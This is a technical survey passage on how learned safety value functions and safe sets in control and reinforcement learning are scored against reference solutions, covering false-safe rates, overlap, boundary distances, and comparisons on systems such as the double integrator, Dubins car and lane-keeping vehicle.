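The number of false-unsafe states can also be divided by the number of states labelled unsafe, the number of truly safe states, or the number of all states. Dividing by the number of truly safe states gives one minus coverage. For someone who relies on the label "safe", the most useful false-safe rate is the fraction of states labelled safe that are actually unsafe.

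### Two classifiers with a 10% error

On the double integrator with limits of ±5, a point moving right at speed v is safe when p + v² ≤ 5. An optimistic classifier that underestimates the stopping distance by 10% uses p + 0.9v² ≤ 5, while a cautious one that overestimates it by 10% uses p + 1.1v² ≤ 5. Both apply the same error to leftward motion and respect the limits of the box. The optimistic region has area 42.16/√0.9 = 44.44 and contains the maximal safe set. The cautious region has area 42.16/√1.1 = 40.20 and lies inside it.

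| Measure | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| False-safe, share of claimed states | 5.1% | 0 |
| False-safe, share of unsafe states | 3.9% | 0 |
| False-safe, share of all states | 2.3% | 0 |
| False-unsafe, share of states labelled unsafe | 0 | 3.3% |
| False-unsafe, share of truly safe states | 0 | 4.7% |
| False-unsafe, share of all states | 0 | 2.0% |
| Coverage | 100% | 95.3% |
| Overlap | 0.949 | 0.953 |

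The overlaps differ by less than half a percentage point, although one classifier sends the point into the wall from 5% of the states it calls safe and the other never does. The reason is visible in an identity that follows directly from the definitions:

1/overlap = 1/(1 − false-safe share of claimed states) + 1/coverage − 1.

This formula counts false-safe and false-unsafe errors equally, so overlap cannot show which of them a region makes. *ConDR* (2026) trains networks to err on the cautious side. Its method made no false-safe errors in four of five training runs on Air3D, an aircraft collision-avoidance problem with three state variables, yet DeepReach had a slightly higher overlap. Overlap is a reasonable summary only when reported with a false-safe rate.

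*ConDR* also computes the overlap between the *unsafe* sets. Here the scores would be 0.961 and 0.967, but they would depend on the sampling box. If the tester sampled positions and speeds up to ±10, most of the added states would be easy to label as unsafe, and both scores would rise above 0.99. The optimistic classifier's false-safe share of unsafe states would fall from 3.9% to 0.6%. Its false-safe share of claimed states would stay at 5.1%, because the larger box adds no claimed states.

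### Distance between boundaries

The scores above measure volume. A *boundary distance* measures how far the learned boundary is from the reference boundary. For a point q and a curve Γ, let d(q, Γ) be the distance from q to the nearest point of Γ. The tester computes this distance from every learned boundary point to the reference boundary, and from every reference boundary point to the learned boundary. Both directions are necessary because if the true boundary has two separate curves and the network has found only one, every learned point lies close to the reference, and only the distances from the missing curve show the error.

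The largest of these distances, the *Hausdorff distance*, is 0.17 for the optimistic classifier and 0.15 for the cautious one, so it doesn't distinguish them either. It has no sign, and it mixes units of position and speed. The optimistic boundary is off by 0.17 in speed where it meets the left wall, and by a full unit of position at the top safe speed of 3.16. Measuring speed in different units would change the score without changing any label.

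### Labels, policies and the reference

A learned safety value usually comes with a policy that picks the control with the highest value. Testers can then compare the labels, the policy's outcomes, and the optimal reference S*.

*Labels against the optimal reference* show whether the network has found the maximal safe set. This needs a grid solution or a formula.

Checking the network's labels against rollouts of the learned policy shows whether the network correctly predicts what that policy will do. This check needs only a simulator, so it is the usual test for systems too large for a grid.

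*Policy outcomes against the optimal reference* show how much of the maximal safe set the policy can actually keep safe.

In Section 4, perfect labels for S* had a false-safe rate of 29% when scored against rollouts of the policy that brakes at 0.25. Against the same rollouts, the optimistic classifier has a rate of 33% and the cautious one 26%, although the cautious classifier makes no false-safe errors against S*.

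A bad policy can also make bad labels look perfect. If a policy always accelerates to the right and eventually crashes from every state, a network that labels every state unsafe predicts the policy's outcomes without error, even though the network's coverage of S* is zero.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in one of their tests. They call the mismatch between a network's values and its own policy's rollouts "estimation error", and the gap between that policy and a near-optimal one "approximation error". The false-success rates they report for a steered car measure estimation error, although an analytic reach-avoid set was available. They also propose simulating the policy and using the outcome as the label. If the simulator is accurate, this makes the false-success rate exactly zero by construction, but that rate doesn't measure how good the policy is.

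A policy may fail from a state inside S*, but it should not succeed from a state outside S*, because no control can keep the system safe from there. If a long rollout does succeed from outside, the cause is probably one of the errors in the reference that Section 2 describes. Reporting such cases helps check the grid solution with little extra work.

### The same name for different errors

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, report the comparisons separately. They use *recovery* to mean coverage. A *false-safe state* is one that the network classifies as safe but that is unsafe in the grid solution by more than a tolerance for grid error. The *collision rate* is the share of rollouts that hit an obstacle when they start from states classified as safe and follow the network's own policy. For a steered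 car in nine obstacle layouts, they report the largest collision rate across the layouts, which an average could hide.

Most papers use fewer terms, and their definitions conflict. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a false positive is a state that is predicted safe but from which the policy fails. In *ConDR*, the network detects *unsafe* states, so a false positive is a safe state classified as unsafe.

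| Source | Name of the dangerous error | What decides that a state is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| *ConDR* | False negative | Reference solution |
| *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* | False positive | Rollouts, or a reference solution for one system that has one |
| Hsu and colleagues | False success | Rollouts of the learned policy |
| Derajić | False-safe | Rollouts of the learned policy |
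| Jang and Xiao | False-safe state | Grid solution, with a tolerance |
| Jang and Xiao | Collision | Rollouts of the learned policy |

A false-safe rate of 1% in one paper and 3% in another is therefore weak evidence about which network is better, because the difference could come from the denominator, the policy, the box or the length of the rollouts. The "ground truth" in a paper may also contain errors. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) measures the overlap of a race car's learned region with a "ground truth proxy", which is itself a learned value function, so sharing the proxy's mistakes raises a network's score.

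### Which starting states to test

Derajić evaluates networks for 15 systems by drawing starting states until about half lie inside the learned region and half outside. He then simulates the system from each start for a fixed time, using the policy derived from the same network. A start counts as safe if the whole trajectory satisfies the constraint. The false-safe rate is the share of starts inside the region that prove unsafe, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of starts outside it that prove safe.

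The even split gives a more precise estimate of the false-safe rate when the region is small. In one of his systems, the trunk of a four-legged robot, the region fills about 7% of the box. Only about 700 of 10,000 uniform starts would fall inside, so if the true false-safe rate were 1%, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. With 5,000 starts inside, the standard error would be 0.14 points. However, pooling the two halves would misstate the error rate over all states. If 5% of such a region were unsafe, false-safe states would fill 0.35% of the box but make up 2.5% of the pooled sample.

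To measure size as well, Derajić reports the *effective safe volume*,

η = vol(Ŝ)/vol(X) · (1 − false-safe rate),

the share of the box that the network labels safe and the rollouts confirm. He estimates the volume from the uniform draws before they are split into halves. The value depends on the box, so it can rank networks for one system but can't compare systems.

η also has to be read with the false-safe rate, as he stresses. On the double integrator, with a policy that brakes fully, the optimistic classifier has η = 0.42 and the cautious one has 0.40. The naive classifier, which labels the entire constraint set safe, also gets 0.42, although 58% of the states it labels safe are not. Labeling more states safe never lowers η for a given policy, so selecting networks by η alone would give a designer no reason to prefer a cautious one.

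The opposite extreme is a network that labels no state safe, which makes its false-safe rate zero divided by zero. Derajić leaves such training runs out of the average false-safe rate and counts them as zero in the average effective volume. The average false-safe rate can therefore include very few runs. For an inverted pendulum trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation alone, four of five runs gave an empty region, so the reported false-safe rate of 100% comes from the fifth run.

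The false-unsafe rate doesn't reliably reveal an empty region either. On a drone that moves only vertically, networks whose training labels came from random control sequences classified no part of the state box as safe, yet their false-unsafe rate was only 4.7%. Derajić's own method confirmed 58% of the same box as safe. The rate was low because the failed networks' policies crashed from almost every starting state, so the label "unsafe" was almost always correct for them. He warns that a low false-unsafe rate alone doesn't show that a region is close to maximal. For the seven systems with at most four state variables, he therefore also reports the overlap with a grid solution, which is zero for those drone networks.

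Short rollouts lower the measured false-safe rate because they miss later crashes. Rollouts may also follow a different policy from the one in use. Derajić's robots, for example, run a filter that changes a planner's commands as little as possible, but his rollouts follow the policy that maximizes the network's value.

### Moving the threshold

All these scores also depend on the threshold above which a state counts as safe. Suppose the optimistic classifier outputs the value min{5 − p − 0.9v², 5 + p, 5 − v} for a point moving right, and the designer accepts only states with a value of at least δ.

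| Threshold δ | False-safe, share of claimed states | Coverage | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 100% | 0.949 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 89% | 0.882 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 78% | 0.780 |

Adjusting the threshold to remove the last false-safe state also excludes 22% of the safe set, because the threshold moves the whole boundary while the error is concentrated at high speeds. The two classifiers looked almost equal at a threshold of zero, but the cautious classifier covers 95% of the safe set with no false-safe states.

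Networks can be compared more fairly by raising each one's threshold until all have the same false-safe rate, then comparing how much of the state space each still labels safe. The verified volume from Section 4 works this way. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* reports it because false-positive and false-negative rates from rollouts measure only whether the value function and policy agree. But researchers again have to choose what failure rate to tolerate. That paper allows 1%, while Feng and colleagues allowed 0.1%, so a larger verified volume in one paper could reflect only a looser limit.

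### A million starts and a hundred slices

*Contract2Reach* gives the clearest case of volume and boundary scores disagreeing. It drew a million starting states uniformly, simulated each under the learned controller, and computed the overlap and the false-safe share of claimed states from the results. The paper's S* is the set that this controller keeps safe, written S^π here, so both scores compare labels with rollouts.

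To score the boundary, they cut 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space and compared the learned curves in each slice with a computed reference. They took the 95th percentile of the distances in each slice, so that a few stray points would not determine the result, and averaged these values over the ten worst slices. Because distances can miss a lost or extra piece of boundary, they also counted the slices where the learned boundary has the wrong number of curves and those where it has none.

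On a vertical drone, the scores mostly agree. The paper's method has an overlap of 0.996 and gets the number of curves wrong on 1% of slices. Plain DeepReach labels nearly everything safe, so its overlap is only 0.186, and it gets the number of curves wrong on every slice.

The other system with a reference has 40 state variables, made up of one "publisher" and 39 "subscribers" that it influences, each with its own control. Its structure allows a nearly exact reference to be computed without a grid. The task is to reach a target, so a state is false-safe if the network predicts that the system will reach the target from there but the controller fails to reach it. The comparison includes DeepReach, the version guided by model predictive control (Section 4), and Steer2Reach, which selects training states along trajectories.

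| Method | Overlap | False-safe | Boundary distance, ten worst slices | Slices with wrong number of curves | Slices with no boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.927 | 6.60% | 0.566 | 58% | 0% |
| Guided DeepReach | 0.983 | 0.25% | 0.424 | 72% | 9% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.968 | 2.53% | 0.553 | 62% | 0% |
| *Contract2Reach* | 0.963 | 3.04% | 0.350 | 27% | 0% |

Guided DeepReach has the best overlap and the lowest false-safe rate, but it produces the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of the slices. On some of those slices, it assigns the whole slice to one class. On one slice, the reference has four curves, and guided DeepReach finds only two at every learning rate the researchers tried. Those two lie close to the reference, so the error appears in the curve count but not in the distance.

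Random sampling error is negligible with a million starts, but even ten million would not have exposed these failures. In each slice, the publisher varies along one axis, a group of subscribers shares a single value along the other, and the remaining subscribers are all fixed at another value. Uniform draws almost never produce such states. Uniform draws also resemble one another. Each variable ranges from −1 to 1, and the average square of the 39 subscriber values falls between 0.24 and 0.43 in about 95% of draws. The researchers avoid uniform sampling when they train the first time slice, because it would place almost all states far from the target, but they still compute the overlap and false-safe rate from uniform starts.

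Whether the slices matter more than the volume depends on where the system will operate. The subscribers all follow the same equation and the same publisher, so groups with nearly equal values are plausible in use. But a count of curves gives a tiny stray loop the same weight as a missing half of the boundary. On random starts, the paper's method also has twelve times the false-safe rate of guided DeepReach, so a designer who expects such starts has good reason to choose guided DeepReach.

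The choice of learning rate adds to the disagreement, because the table shows each method at the rate that gave it the highest overlap. At that rate, guided DeepReach has the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of slices, compared with an average of 52% over all the learning rates tested. For the paper's own method, the figure is 27% at the chosen rate and 37% on average.

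## What have comparisons in low-dimensional problems found?

Researchers have checked learned regions on a few small systems, and the regions usually have roughly the right shape. It is often unclear how closely they match the correct set, because several papers give only a plot in which two curves nearly coincide. Other papers give numbers, but these do not always measure the distance from the correct set.

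### One policy for the task and for safety

Yu and colleagues use the double integrator from the 2019 benchmarks of Fisac and colleagues, who introduced the discounted safety equation (Section 3). Solving that equation gives a policy that ignores the task and always picks the safest control, even far from danger. *Reachability constrained reinforcement learning* (RCRL) instead trains a single policy to both earn reward and stay safe.

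The method uses four networks. One estimates the policy's future reward J(x), and another estimates its safety value V^π(x), using the discounted equation with the policy's own control in place of the best one. The third network is the policy. The fourth gives every state a weight λ(x) ≥ 0, called a multiplier. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average of

J(x) + λ(x) · V^π(x)

over the starting states, and adjusts the multiplier to decrease it. The multiplier therefore grows wherever V^π(x) is negative and shrinks wherever it is positive. If some policy can keep the state safe, the growth stops once training has found such a policy. If the state is doomed, V^π(x) stays negative and the multiplier climbs to a preset cap. The reward term then hardly matters, and the policy only tries to keep the worst violation small. In this way the method treats safe and doomed states differently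 without knowing S* in advance.

The two value estimates update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Yu and colleagues prove that, with this ordering and finitely many states and controls, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. They also show that if the starting states cover S*, any policy that meets the constraint at every starting state in S* has S^π = S*.

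Their test uses the limits from Section 1, and the reference comes from the Level Set Toolbox. They plot the learned region over the reference and describe the match as exact, but give no error rate. The same plot shows regions for two versions of model predictive control. The first version requires each plan to end in a known safe set, and its region is close to the reference, with some discretization error. The second uses a barrier condition, and its region is visibly smaller.

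A plot can hide a fair amount of error. On a plot five centimetres wide that covers ten units, a line half a millimetre thick covers 0.1 units. Moving the curved sides of the safe set by that much changes its area by about 5% (Section 2).

Two errors could also cancel. RCRL learns the safety value of its own policy, so a perfect critic would show S^π rather than S*. A policy that brakes at 0.45 instead of 0.5 keeps only 95% of S* safe. Discounting pushes the learned boundary outward, so it could make the learned set look like S* in the plot. Simulating the policy from states near the boundary would show whether it keeps them safe, and this takes seconds on a system with two state variables.

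The task reward affects how hard the test is. Yu and colleagues print it as ‖x‖² + a², where x is the state and a the acceleration. An agent that maximizes it would keep the point at the edge of the safe set, which makes safety difficult. If the formula is really a cost to be minimized, the agent would move the point towards the centre, and the constraint would rarely affect it.

The paper also plots slices of a learned region for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must stay between two heights. The region shrinks when the quadrotor moves vertically, as it should. However, the system has six state variables, and the paper has no reference set to compare the region with.

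### Starting from a doomed state

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in RCRL that comparing regions would not reveal. They started the same double integrator inside the constraint set but outside the maximal safe set, where a violation is certain. In their plot, the RCRL policy's trajectories leave the constraint set and never get back into the maximal safe set, while those of their own method, RESPO, do.

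The cause is the safety value, which depends only on the worst moment of a trajectory. Take the point from Section 1 that starts at position 0 with speed 3. Even full braking only stops it at 9, so no policy can achieve a worst margin better than −4. If it then keeps accelerating to the left, it re-enters the box ten seconds after the start, at a speed of 2, and can stay inside from then on. If it stays at 9 forever instead, its worst margin is still −4. Both trajectories therefore have the same safety value, and training on that value outside the safe set does not reward a policy for returning.

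The test makes this weakness look larger than it would with a graded margin. Ganai and colleagues set the cost to 1 outside the box and 0 inside it, to emphasize how often violations occur. With that cost, every trajectory from a doomed state has the same worst value, even one that accelerates to the right forever. With a graded margin, the policy would learn to brake but not to return, so the criticism holds for both kinds of cost.

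RESPO replaces the worst violation with the discounted sum of violations. In the example, the point spends eight seconds outside the box if it returns. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, the sum counted from the first violation is about 55 if the point returns and 100 if it parks at 9. For deterministic systems with γ close enough to 1, the paper proves that the best policy under this objective re-enters its safe set whenever some policy can.

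To decide how much weight the task should get, RESPO trains another network p(x) with the update

p(x) ← max{ 1 if x is in the failure set and 0 otherwise, γ p(x′) }.

In a deterministic system, this gives γ^N when the policy first fails after N steps, like one of the safety critics in Section 4. The reward has weight 1 − p(x), and the summed violations have weight p(x) in addition to their multiplier. The network p has to learn more slowly than the policy. When Ganai and colleagues made it learn faster in larger tasks, it tracked the current policy's failures instead of those of a nearly safest policy, and the trained policies became too cautious to earn much reward.

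None of this changes which states are safe. RCRL may identify the boundary of S* correctly and still behave badly outside it. That behaviour matters if model error or a gust of wind can take the real system across the boundary.

### A particle that cannot turn back

Hsu and colleagues test their reach-avoid equation on the drifting particle from Section 1, in an arena with three obstacles. Simple geometry gives the exact reach-avoid set.

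The first learner stores its values in a table with 81 × 241 = 19,521 cells, and training gradually raises γ towards 1. At small γ the learned region barely extends beyond the target. As γ rises, the region grows until it nearly fills the analytic set, without ever extending outside it. The discounted reach-avoid equation predicts this behaviour (Section 3). The second learner replaces the table with a neural network. Its regions mostly stay inside the analytic set, with some errors near the boundary. Hsu and colleagues present both results as plots.

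The particle is an easy test for a learning algorithm. It always rises, so it never returns to an earlier state and leaves the arena after a limited number of steps. The correct value at any height depends only on values higher up, so a wrong estimate cannot persist as it can for a point at rest. Even the undiscounted update would therefore converge. The experiment is a good check on the direction of the discounting error, but it does not test the problem that discounting was meant to solve.

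The same paper compares the reach-avoid equation with ordinary summed costs. In the summed version, each step in the target earns 1, each step in the failure set incurs a penalty ρ, and all other steps count as zero. Hsu and colleagues trained 50 networks for each setting and ran each resulting policy from 1,281 starting states. They plotted the fraction of successful runs next to the fraction of those starting states in the analytic set.

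No policy can succeed from outside the reach-avoid set, so if the fraction of states from which a policy succeeds equals the fraction in the set, the policy succeeds from exactly the states in the set. The reach-avoid networks ended with a higher success rate than the networks trained on summed costs, even when the latter used a well-chosen penalty of ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.1, the summed version also learned much more slowly. Its trajectories often passed close to obstacles because the summed cost does not reward keeping a distance from them.

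The gap widened in a second arena with two thin obstacles. The reach-avoid policy had the correct outcome almost everywhere except near the top boundary of the set, while the summed version was correct only close to the target. The summed version's training runs ended only at the edge of the arena, so a run could pass through an obstacle and continue. Suppose crossing takes two steps at ρ = 1, and the particle reaches the target at step 20 and spends ten steps there. With the γ = 0.95 that Hsu and colleagues used for the summed version, the discounted penalty for crossing is 1.95 and the discounted reward at the target is 2.88, so the agent does better by hitting the obstacle.

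Ending each run at the first collision removes that incentive, and it improved the results at the sides of the arena. But in the middle, below the obstacles, the policies still failed to steer around them. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the sudden jump in value at an obstacle is hard to pass on to the states below it.

The comparison is flawed because the summed version used a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and the reach-avoid version used γ = 0.9999. A target 100 steps away keeps 0.6% of its value with γ = 0.95 and 99% with γ = 0.9999. Some of the failures far from the target could therefore come from the discount factor rather than from summing the costs.

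### A steered car, scored against its own policy

The next system in the paper is a *Dubins car*, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and has a limited turning rate. Its state is two position coordinates and a heading. It must reach a round target in the middle of a round arena of radius 1 without leaving the arena.

Hsu and colleagues use two versions of the car problem, both with a speed of 0.5. In the first, the car turns at up to 0.833 radians per second, giving it a minimum turning radius of 0.6, and the target has a radius of 0.5. In the second, the car turns at up to 0.667 radians per second, giving it a minimum turning radius of 0.75, and the target has a radius of 0.4.

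The difference matters for a car that is driving along the edge of the arena and must turn as hard as possible to stay inside. The faster-turning car passes within 0.2 of the centre and so crosses its target. The slower-turning car comes no closer than 0.5, so it can circle safely forever but never reach its target. It is therefore in the maximal safe set but outside the reach-avoid set.

Conversely, a state can be in the reach-avoid set but outside the maximal safe set. From the centre of the arena, even the faster-turning car cannot avoid a later crash, because its tightest circle extends to 1.2. The centre still belongs in the reach-avoid set because the car has already reached the target there. The maximal safe set would be the wrong reference for both cars.

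The learned values were poor. Hsu and colleagues write that the network does not accurately approximate the analytic value function. They plot the outcomes of 50 trained policies beside the analytic set, but give no error rate for that comparison. As Section 5 noted, their numbers instead compare the labels of the network with simulated runs of its own policy:

| Car | Predicted success, policy failed | Predicted failure, policy succeeded |
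|---|---|---|
| Fast turning | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Slow turning | 7.9% | 2.5% |

The number of false successes is still an upper limit on the number of false-safe labels against the analytic set. The policy must fail from any state outside that set, so if the network predicts success there, the state also counts as a false success in the simulations. Some of the 6.6% may be states where the label was right and the policy made a mistake.

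Every false failure in the simulations is also a false-unsafe label, because any state from which the policy succeeds must be in the analytic set. The network may have further false-unsafe labels at states where the policy fails but a better one would succeed. Simulating the policy does not reveal these labels, so it cannot measure how much of the analytic set the network missed.

These limits apply to counts of states and assume an accurate simulator. They apply to percentages only if both comparisons use the same denominator, and the paper does not define the denominator where it reports the rates. Replacing the network's labels with simulated outcomes removes the false successes. Section 7 examines this correction.

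### The 2026 equations

Each of the two 2026 formulations that keep the sign of the value at any discount (Section 3) has its own checks. Solanki and colleagues also use a double integrator, but the task is to reach a disc around the origin, which is the state where the point is at rest in the middle.

In their first check, which involves no learning, the researchers solve the classical equation and their running-cost equation on the same 501 × 501 grid, with position and speed between −10 and 10. Every state inside the classical reachable set has a negative running-cost value, as the theory requires. The running-cost value is exactly zero everywhere else, which leaves no clean zero contour to plot, so the researchers had to overlay the classical contour.

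The second check compares a trained network with a semi-Lagrangian solution on a 201 × 201 grid covering positions and velocities from −2.5 to 2.5. Both use a time step of 0.05 seconds and a discount factor of γ = e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951 per step, so a mismatch in these settings can't explain any difference between them. The average absolute difference is 0.0215 and the largest is 0.1006.

These are errors in the value. This version of the problem has no boundary on which to test the labels, because a point that can accelerate in both directions can reach the disc from any position and speed, given enough time. The infinite-horizon value is therefore negative everywhere, and the correct label is the same across the whole plane.

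An error of 0.02 is also hard to judge, because discounting shrinks the value by a factor of e for every second before arrival. If the acceleration limit is 1, a point at position 2.5 with speed 2.5 needs about seven seconds to come to rest at the centre, so its true value is roughly a thousandth of the value there. Unless the running cost is very large, an error of 0.02 is enough to change the sign at that point. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning updates can closely reproduce the numerical solution where the values are large, but it provides little evidence about distant states, where the advantage of a sign-keeping equation should appear.

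Solanki and colleagues also train networks for integrators with four and six state variables. They report that the training errors for the learning update and the differential equation both fell, but they do not compare these networks with a reference solution.

El-Hajj and colleagues report that their discounted minimum agrees closely with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions, and that its zero contours line up with the reference, on systems that include the steered car from Section 3. Aligned contours are better evidence that the labels are correct than a small average error in the value, because the label changes at the contour. Comparing contours works best over a finite horizon, because the infinite-horizon value is flat at zero on one side of the boundary (Section 3).

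### A lane-keeping vehicle

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports a direct count against a numerical reference for a vehicle whose state is its position across the lane, its speed and its heading. The vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and turn at up to 1 radian per second. It must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre and keep its heading within 60 degrees of the lane's direction.

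For the coverage study, the researchers trained a separate backup policy (Section 4) that had three seconds to reach the base set. They computed the maximal control-invariant set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and compared it with the learned region on a 256 × 241 grid of positions and headings at a speed of 5 m/s. The learned region covered 98.18% of the grid points that the solver marked safe.

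A vehicle heading towards the edge of the lane does best to brake and straighten up as hard as it can. By hand calculation, a vehicle that does this from 5 m/s and 60 degrees drifts about 1.59 metres sideways before it stops. Repeating the calculation for every angle shows that about 82% of the allowed positions and headings are safe at this speed. The naive classifier that accepts every allowed state would cover the whole safe set, but about 18% of the states it accepted would be unsafe. The learned region covers nearly as much of the safe set and, if the simulation is accurate, contains no unsafe states. If the 1.82% of the safe set that it misses lies along the set's curved edges, the learned boundary is about 5 centimetres too cautious on average, in a lane 3.6 metres wide.

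The deadline may explain some of the missing states. After an emergency stop at the edge, the vehicle has three seconds in all to return to the base set, which consists of states around the middle of the lane at 5 m/s.

A result from the shorter deadline does point to learning errors. With one second to reach the base set, the learned policy recovered 99.08% of the states from which a simpler, hand-designed controller succeeds. It failed from the other 0.92%, which are certainly recoverable because the hand-designed controller recovers them.

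The study covers only 5 m/s, a favourable speed because it is the one the base set requires. At 12 m/s, which is within the range the researchers used elsewhere, straightening up from 60 degrees takes 5.1 metres of sideways travel, more than the full width of the lane. Slowing to 5 m/s would also take 1.4 of the three seconds the vehicle has. Coverage may well be lower at 12 m/s.

The paper does not report a false-safe rate for the comparison. In theory the rate is zero, so a nonzero rate would have revealed an error in the reference or the simulation.

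### The results side by side

| System | Source | Compared with | Result | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, stay in a box | Yu and colleagues | Level-set solution | Regions appear to coincide | Plot |
| Double integrator, doomed starts | Ganai and colleagues | RCRL and RESPO trajectories | Only RESPO returns to the safe set | Plot |
| Drifting particle, table | Hsu and colleagues | Analytic set | Learned region inside the set, approaching it as γ rises | Plot |
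| Drifting particle, network | Hsu and colleagues | Analytic set | Mostly inside, errors near the boundary | Plot |
| Dubins car | Hsu and colleagues | The policy's own runs | False success 6.6% and 7.9%, false failure 5.1% and 2.5% | Rates |
| Double integrator, reach a disc | Solanki and colleagues | Semi-Lagrangian solution | Value error 0.0215 on average, 0.1006 at most | Errors in value |
| Systems including a steered car | El-Hajj and colleagues | Hamilton-Jacobi solutions | Close values, aligned zero contours | Contours |
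| Lane-keeping vehicle at 5 m/s | *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | Hamilton-Jacobi solution | 98.18% coverage | Rate |

The results suggest that learned values can be close to the reference on average in problems with two or three state variables. The main exception is the 2021 Dubins car result. Guided DeepReach and *Contract2Reach* have also done well since then on the vertical drone from Sections 4 and 5.

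There is less evidence that the remaining mistakes are concentrated at the boundary. Hsu and colleagues observed this directly for the particle. For accurate networks, it also follows from the arithmetic in Section 2, because a small error can change a label only where the true value is close to zero. On the double integrator of Section 1, an error of 0.0215 could change labels only in a band with about 1.3% of the maximal safe set's area.

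No row in the table gives a false-safe rate measured against an independently computed set. The Dubins car's false successes come closest, but they give only an upper bound on the number of such errors. Computing the rate would have taken little extra work in most of these experiments, since the researchers already had the reference and the learned region on the same grid.

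## Why do learned regions err near the boundary, and what corrects them?

A state's label depends only on the sign of its safety value, so a network can estimate most values badly and still label nearly every state correctly. Near the boundary the true value is close to zero, so a small error can flip the label. An error of e moves the boundary by about e divided by the slope of the value there. At the far wall of the double integrator, the value falls by 1 per unit of position, so an error of 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.1 units. If the slope were 0.1, the same error would move it by 1 unit.

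That explains where the wrong labels appear, but not why the errors there are often large or why so many fall on the unsafe side.

### Where the errors come from

Few training states lie near the boundary. On the double integrator with limits of ±5, only about 2% of uniformly drawn states have a value within 0.1 of zero. Samples also lie further apart when there are more state variables. Ten thousand points on an even grid are spaced 1% of the box's width apart in two dimensions and 40% in ten.

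*Contract2Reach* places extra training states on the boundary by bisection. It takes two states from recent simulations, one with a positive estimated value and one with a negative, and repeatedly halves the line between them to find where the sign changes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which learns from recorded driving data, gives more weight to states whose estimated value is near zero. Both methods use the network's estimates to locate the boundary. If the network gives an unsafe state a value of 3, reweighting makes that state count for less, even though its label is wrong. Bisection can miss a pocket of unsafe states if the network gives every visited state in it a positive value.

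Errors also build up because the learner trains each value on its own estimate for the next state (*bootstrapping*). A double integrator at speed 3 needs 60 steps of 0.1 seconds to stop, so the label of a boundary state at that speed depends on a chain of about 60 estimates. If each one is 0.01 too high, the total error is 0.6. Taking the maximum over controls pushes the errors upward, because it tends to pick the control the network overrates most. In simulated tasks with a humanoid robot, Chen and colleagues found that their longer updates (Section 3) gave earlier warning of safety violations. They conclude that single-step bootstrapping does not reliably pass information about distant failures back to earlier states.

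Training may also have rarely covered the states that decide the label. Hsu and colleagues trained a network to play both sides of a game in which one steered car, the attacker, must reach a target before another car, the defender, catches it. They then replaced the defender's learned policy with each of the 59,049 possible sequences of ten turning commands. For 33% of the sampled starts from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. In one case, the learned defender had made an odd clockwise turn that led to a combination of positions that was rare in training, where the network's value was inaccurate.

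### How large can the errors become?

*Contract2Reach* cites a standard bound from Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook *Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2018). Let β be the contraction factor of the update, δ the largest error in any single fit, and ε the largest loss from choosing a control that is not quite the best one for the current estimate. After many updates, the value of the resulting policy differs from the best possible value by at most

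(ε + 2βδ) / (1 − β)².

The square appears because errors accumulate in two separate ways. Fitting errors can add up to δ/(1 − β) in the value, as in Section 3. A policy based on a value with error e can then select a control whose next state is up to 2e worse than the best one. It can repeat that mistake at every step, for a total loss of 2βe/(1 − β). Substituting δ/(1 − β) for e gives the formula with ε = 0.

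With β = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0, the bound is 19.8. The highest safety value on the double integrator is 5, so even a policy that fails from every state would satisfy the bound. At β = 0.9999, the bound is almost 200,000. With β = 0.5, which *Contract2Reach* gets by making its two step sizes equal, the bound is 0.004 for each time slice.

Like the bounds in Section 3, this bound describes the worst case and relies on assumptions that training does not guarantee. It cannot certify a region learned with weak discounting, even when every fit is accurate to within 0.001.

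### A perfect fit that is too optimistic

Training on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation avoids bootstrapping but has a bias of its own. Jang and Xiao proved in November 2026 that, without disturbances, fitting the equation as an equality can land only on or above the true value. In terms of the time τ that remains, the equation for a learned function W is

0 = min{ ℓ − W, max over u of ∇W · f(x, u) − ∂W/∂τ }.

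The theorem covers any W that equals ℓ at τ = 0, satisfies the equation everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and is *Lipschitz*, meaning its slope never exceeds a fixed limit.

Wherever W is below the margin ℓ, the equation implies that even the best control only holds W constant, so W cannot rise along any trajectory. On the best trajectory from a state, W first equals the margin at τ = 0 at the latest. The starting value of W is at least that margin, which is at least the worst margin on the trajectory, V, so W ≥ V. The equation does not force W down to V at kinks, where the gradient does not exist.

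For example, suppose a point moves towards a barrier at speed 1 and can steer sideways at up to speed 1. Let d be its distance from the barrier and y its sideways offset. The margin at the barrier is −1 − |y|, so the point fails wherever it crosses, and least badly in the middle. If the horizon is long enough for it to arrive, and the margin is high enough elsewhere, the true value in the middle is −1. But the function

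W = −1 − |y| + d

also satisfies the equation at every state except those with y = 0. Three units from the barrier in the middle, it gives 2 and labels a doomed state safe. It counts three seconds of steering towards the middle as an improvement, although the point is already there.

A smooth network that learned this solution would round off the ridge at y = 0 and violate the equation in a narrow strip. If the strip is 0.01 wide and the training region is 10 wide, only one random sample in a thousand lands in it. The average training error can therefore be tiny even when the label is wrong over a large area.

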